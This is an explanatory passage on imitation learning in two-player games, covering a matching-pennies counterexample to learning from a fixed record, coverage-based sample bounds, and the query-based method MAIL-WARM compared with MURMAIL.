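The counterexample needs only three states. At the start, player 2 can move to a harmless state where both players earn nothing, or to one where they play a version of matching pennies that favours player 1. For example, player 1 might win 1 when the coins match and lose 0.5 when they differ. Player 1 would then gain 0.25 a round on average by tossing a fair coin, so a sensible player 2 never chooses the matching-pennies state, and the record contains no games played there. If the copy of player 1 always shows heads in that state, player 2 can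 go there, show tails, and win 0.5 in every remaining round.

Tossing a fair coin would protect the copy in this version. But the learner doesn't know the payoffs, and the proof uses different versions of the game that the learner can't tell apart. Going to that state would be a mistake against the original player 1, so a record that covers everything a rational opponent might do can still omit it. Freihaut and colleagues proved that any method with only a fixed record can fail in such games. Together, the two copies could lose at least $(T-1)/60$ to best-responding opponents, however large the record.

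If the record covers all the relevant states, a learner needs at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations to bring that combined amount down to $\varepsilon$. Here $C$ measures how much more often a best response to some policy, sensible or not, would visit a state than the record does. The bound for cloning has the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ but grows with $C^2$. A better method could therefore need less coverage than cloning, but its error could not shrink much faster as demonstrations are added.

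A learner that can query the players doesn't need the record to cover these states. The bound on queries for an earlier method, MURMAIL, grew like $1/\varepsilon^8$, so halving the error could take 256 times as many queries. Freihaut and colleagues' method, MAIL-WARM, needs only four times as many. It first learns how to reach each state at each step while the other player follows the equilibrium policy, so it can query the players in situations they would normally avoid. In grid worlds where cloning failed, MAIL-WARM did better than other methods that use queries.

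The bound is still far too large to use for planning. It grows like $T^7S^3A^3/\varepsilon^2$, where $T$ is the number of decisions, $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions available to whichever player has more, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. For three states, two actions, ten decisions and an error of 0.1, that is about $2\times10^{11}$ queries, before constant and logarithmic factors.
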